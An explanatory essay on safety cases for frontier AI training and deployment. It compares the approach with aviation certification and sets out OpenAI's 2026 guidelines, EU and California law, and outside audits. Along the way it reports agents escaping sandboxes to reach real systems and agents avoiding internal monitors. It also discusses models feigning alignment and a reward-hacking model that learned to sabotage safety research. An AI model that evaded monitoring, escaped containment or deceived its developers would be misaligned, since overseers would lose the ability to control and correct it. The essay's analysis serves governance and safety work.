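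Safety cases can support decisions at any stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, covers decisions both to develop and to deploy a system. In the paper, development includes training and fine-tuning, and deployment includes using a model for real tasks inside the company.

### The argument from safety engineering

Most later work on AI safety cases has concentrated on deployment, and Feakins and colleagues think this discards much of what makes the method useful. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is taken apart. AI developers have tended to build a model first, then test it for dangerous abilities and argue from the results that it is safe. They justify safety cases by pointing to nuclear power and aviation, but the comparison doesn't support them if they leave out the techniques those industries use.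 An aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its development, and test flights provide only part of the evidence for it.

Feakins and colleagues work through an example with two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For weapons, the developer starts with the pre-training data, which contain some of the dangerous knowledge. They assume that filtering can't remove all of this knowledge, so the developer adds training with human feedback. That leaves gaps too, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model written safety rules, and records the risk that remains.

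Engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they settle for reducing it. *Deep Ignorance* showed that safeguards built by filtering the pre-training data can withstand later fine-tuning far better than those built by refusal training. A developer who starts the safety case after pre-training would have to train a new model to filter its data.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the developer trained the model to pass that test. A reviewer can find out whether this happened only from training records, which is another reason to collect evidence early.

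A safety case that starts early can still be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and left many hazards unresolved. Engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could make the same mistake.

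They are less convincing on how to set the acceptable risk. If a model had even a tiny chance of ending civilisation, multiplying probability by severity would give an effectively infinite risk. They suggest the "reasonably practicable" standard instead, but somebody would still have to judge which costs are grossly disproportionate to preventing such a catastrophe.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

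Regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one failure per billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence through testing, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, equivalent to one aircraft flying continuously for more than 340,000 years.

Regulators therefore also examine how the manufacturer developed the aircraft. For software, American and European authorities accept a standard called DO-178C, which requires more evidence when the consequences of a failure are worse. At the strictest level, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tests must show that every condition in the code can affect the decision it belongs to. Someone other than the author must check much of the work, and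 regulators can inspect it at several points between the first plans and the finished product.

Language-model developers can't rule out rare failures by testing either, so evidence about how they built the model is attractive. But nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not attack other companies" to particular weights. A review of the data and rewards shows what the training encouraged, but the model may have learned something else. In Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking, a model rewarded for cheating on its training tasks also learned to sabotage safety research.

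Decades of accident statistics also support aviation's process, whereas nobody knows how much a given review of training data lowers a model's failure rate. Europe's aviation regulator has drafted guidance on "learning assurance", which replaces some of the tracing with requirements for data, training and verification. The guidance is meant for systems with a defined task, which a general assistant doesn't have.

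Test flights are a better comparison. A prototype needs special permission to fly, and American rules confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with little air traffic. The manufacturer has to limit the harm a crash would do, but doesn't yet have to show that the aircraft is ready for passengers. A safety case for a training run can likewise rely mostly on containment, since the model's behaviour is still changing.

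### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, a week into its pause, OpenAI published guidelines of this kind, titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It expects to have difficulty matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

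According to the Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover three areas:

- **Alignment.** Staff and AI agents review the training data, adjust the graders and repair tasks that reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and adapts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the sandbox and the computers it runs on, and red teams keep attacking them. The company stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
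- **Monitoring.** The monitors must miss few cases of known kinds of misbehaviour, and every priority alert has a deadline for a response.

The documentation then goes through a review:

1. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
2. The training team replies to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
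4. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the company should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as training another model on it, and undo the effects.

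The dissenting report is the best protection here against paper safety, because its author's job is to find fault. But the author and everyone with a veto work for the company whose schedule is at stake.

The automatic pause stops a run only if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. On 20 September a person responded within three minutes, so this rule would not have stopped the run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter rules. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the work.

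By November OpenAI had also made the stop automatic when a monitor detects that a model in research has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The automatic stop matters more than this speed, because most of the delay on 20 September occurred while people were still investigating the alert.

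Some insiders doubt that more rules will be enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the problem was the company's culture. He complained that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

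### Safeguards from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review examines the model and its safeguards. The table draws on the summary by 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated research computers | Containment and monitoring |
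| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous actions, monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers, investigation of misuse afterwards |

The evidence changes most at the second stage. During research, a good sandbox limits the damage even if the model misbehaves. Once staff use the model outside the sandbox, the company depends much more on the model behaving well, which is harder to show. OpenAI therefore tests for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and has the model replay past coding tasks before it allows internal use. It tests further before release, when it must also consider customers who want to cause harm.

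OpenAI's earlier policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, required less before release. A model with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment, and only a "Critical" one needed them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical. This was a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, which mainly involved a different model. A rule based on capability thresholds does not protect people from a model that is dangerous below the threshold or that the company has not yet assessed.

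The stricter approach requires more computing and delays training. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act is the strictest law on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from development. Before release, companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also submit a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, much as a safety case would.

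However, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the agents' escapes hardly fit that definition.

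A stronger argument for the Commission is that both companies sell other models in Europe, and their duty to manage those models' risks covers development. This argument is weakest for a research model that nobody intended to sell. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month, so the question may soon get an official answer.

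California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they decide whether to use a frontier model extensively inside the company and how they handle the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on it.

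OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 in response to both laws, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

SB 53 doesn't require a safety case before training, and its incident-reporting rules may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. A company must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

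The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

| Rule | Training | Internal use | Release | Legally binding |
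|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Disputed | Risk assessment and reduction | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No approval needed | Published policy and regular risk summaries | Published report | Yes |
| White House accord | Depends on the standards due in January | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | No |
| OpenAI's own rules | Safety documentation and possible veto | Safety review | Safety review | No |

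### What outside auditors can check

Auditors can check containment and monitoring more easily than a model's character. They can attack a sandbox, compare the list of training runs with the list of monitored runs, and measure how quickly staff answered past alerts. They can also read the dissenting report and see whether the training team changed anything in response.

An audit in October showed how useful this can be. Two researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. According to METR, they found that agents could avoid monitoring in several ways, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when the tests began. In August OpenAI had said such runs were one of the two areas its earlier monitoring focused on. The two statements may refer to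 different systems, but someone who read only OpenAI's account would have had no reason to ask whether these runs were monitored. Since August OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Auditors can't certify that a model will behave well, since tests miss rare failures and a model may recognise that it is being tested. An audit during training also describes weights that will soon change. Auditors depend on the company to tell them what has changed, and even a government auditor may not be told. America's aviation regulator delegated much of its review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. Late in development, Boeing made one of the aircraft's flight-control systems much more powerful, and key officials at the regulator didn't know about the change. The system contributed to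 two crashes that killed 346 people.

OpenAI's guidelines call for enough access for auditors to verify a safety case, but informal contact with staff matters too. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that their dismissal from OpenAI has made colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but auditors with three weeks to examine a company this large need employees who will tell them where to look.

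### The case for waiting until release

There are good reasons to keep the main assessment at release. Evidence about a half-trained model's behaviour soon goes out of date. Release exposes the most people to the model, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back. A regulator can also see a release, whereas a training run is easy to hide. In a 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions, though they noted that their framework could be adapted to training.

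Early requirements can also slow safety research. After the July incident, OpenAI kept many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work was also delayed, although OpenAI moved it first.

These are strong arguments against requiring proof that an unfinished model behaves well. They are weaker against requiring proof that it is contained, because that evidence concerns the sandbox and the monitors, which don't change with every training step. The evidence can still go out of date, because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold a model that is better at hacking. The developer therefore has to repeat the attacks on the sandbox as the model improves.
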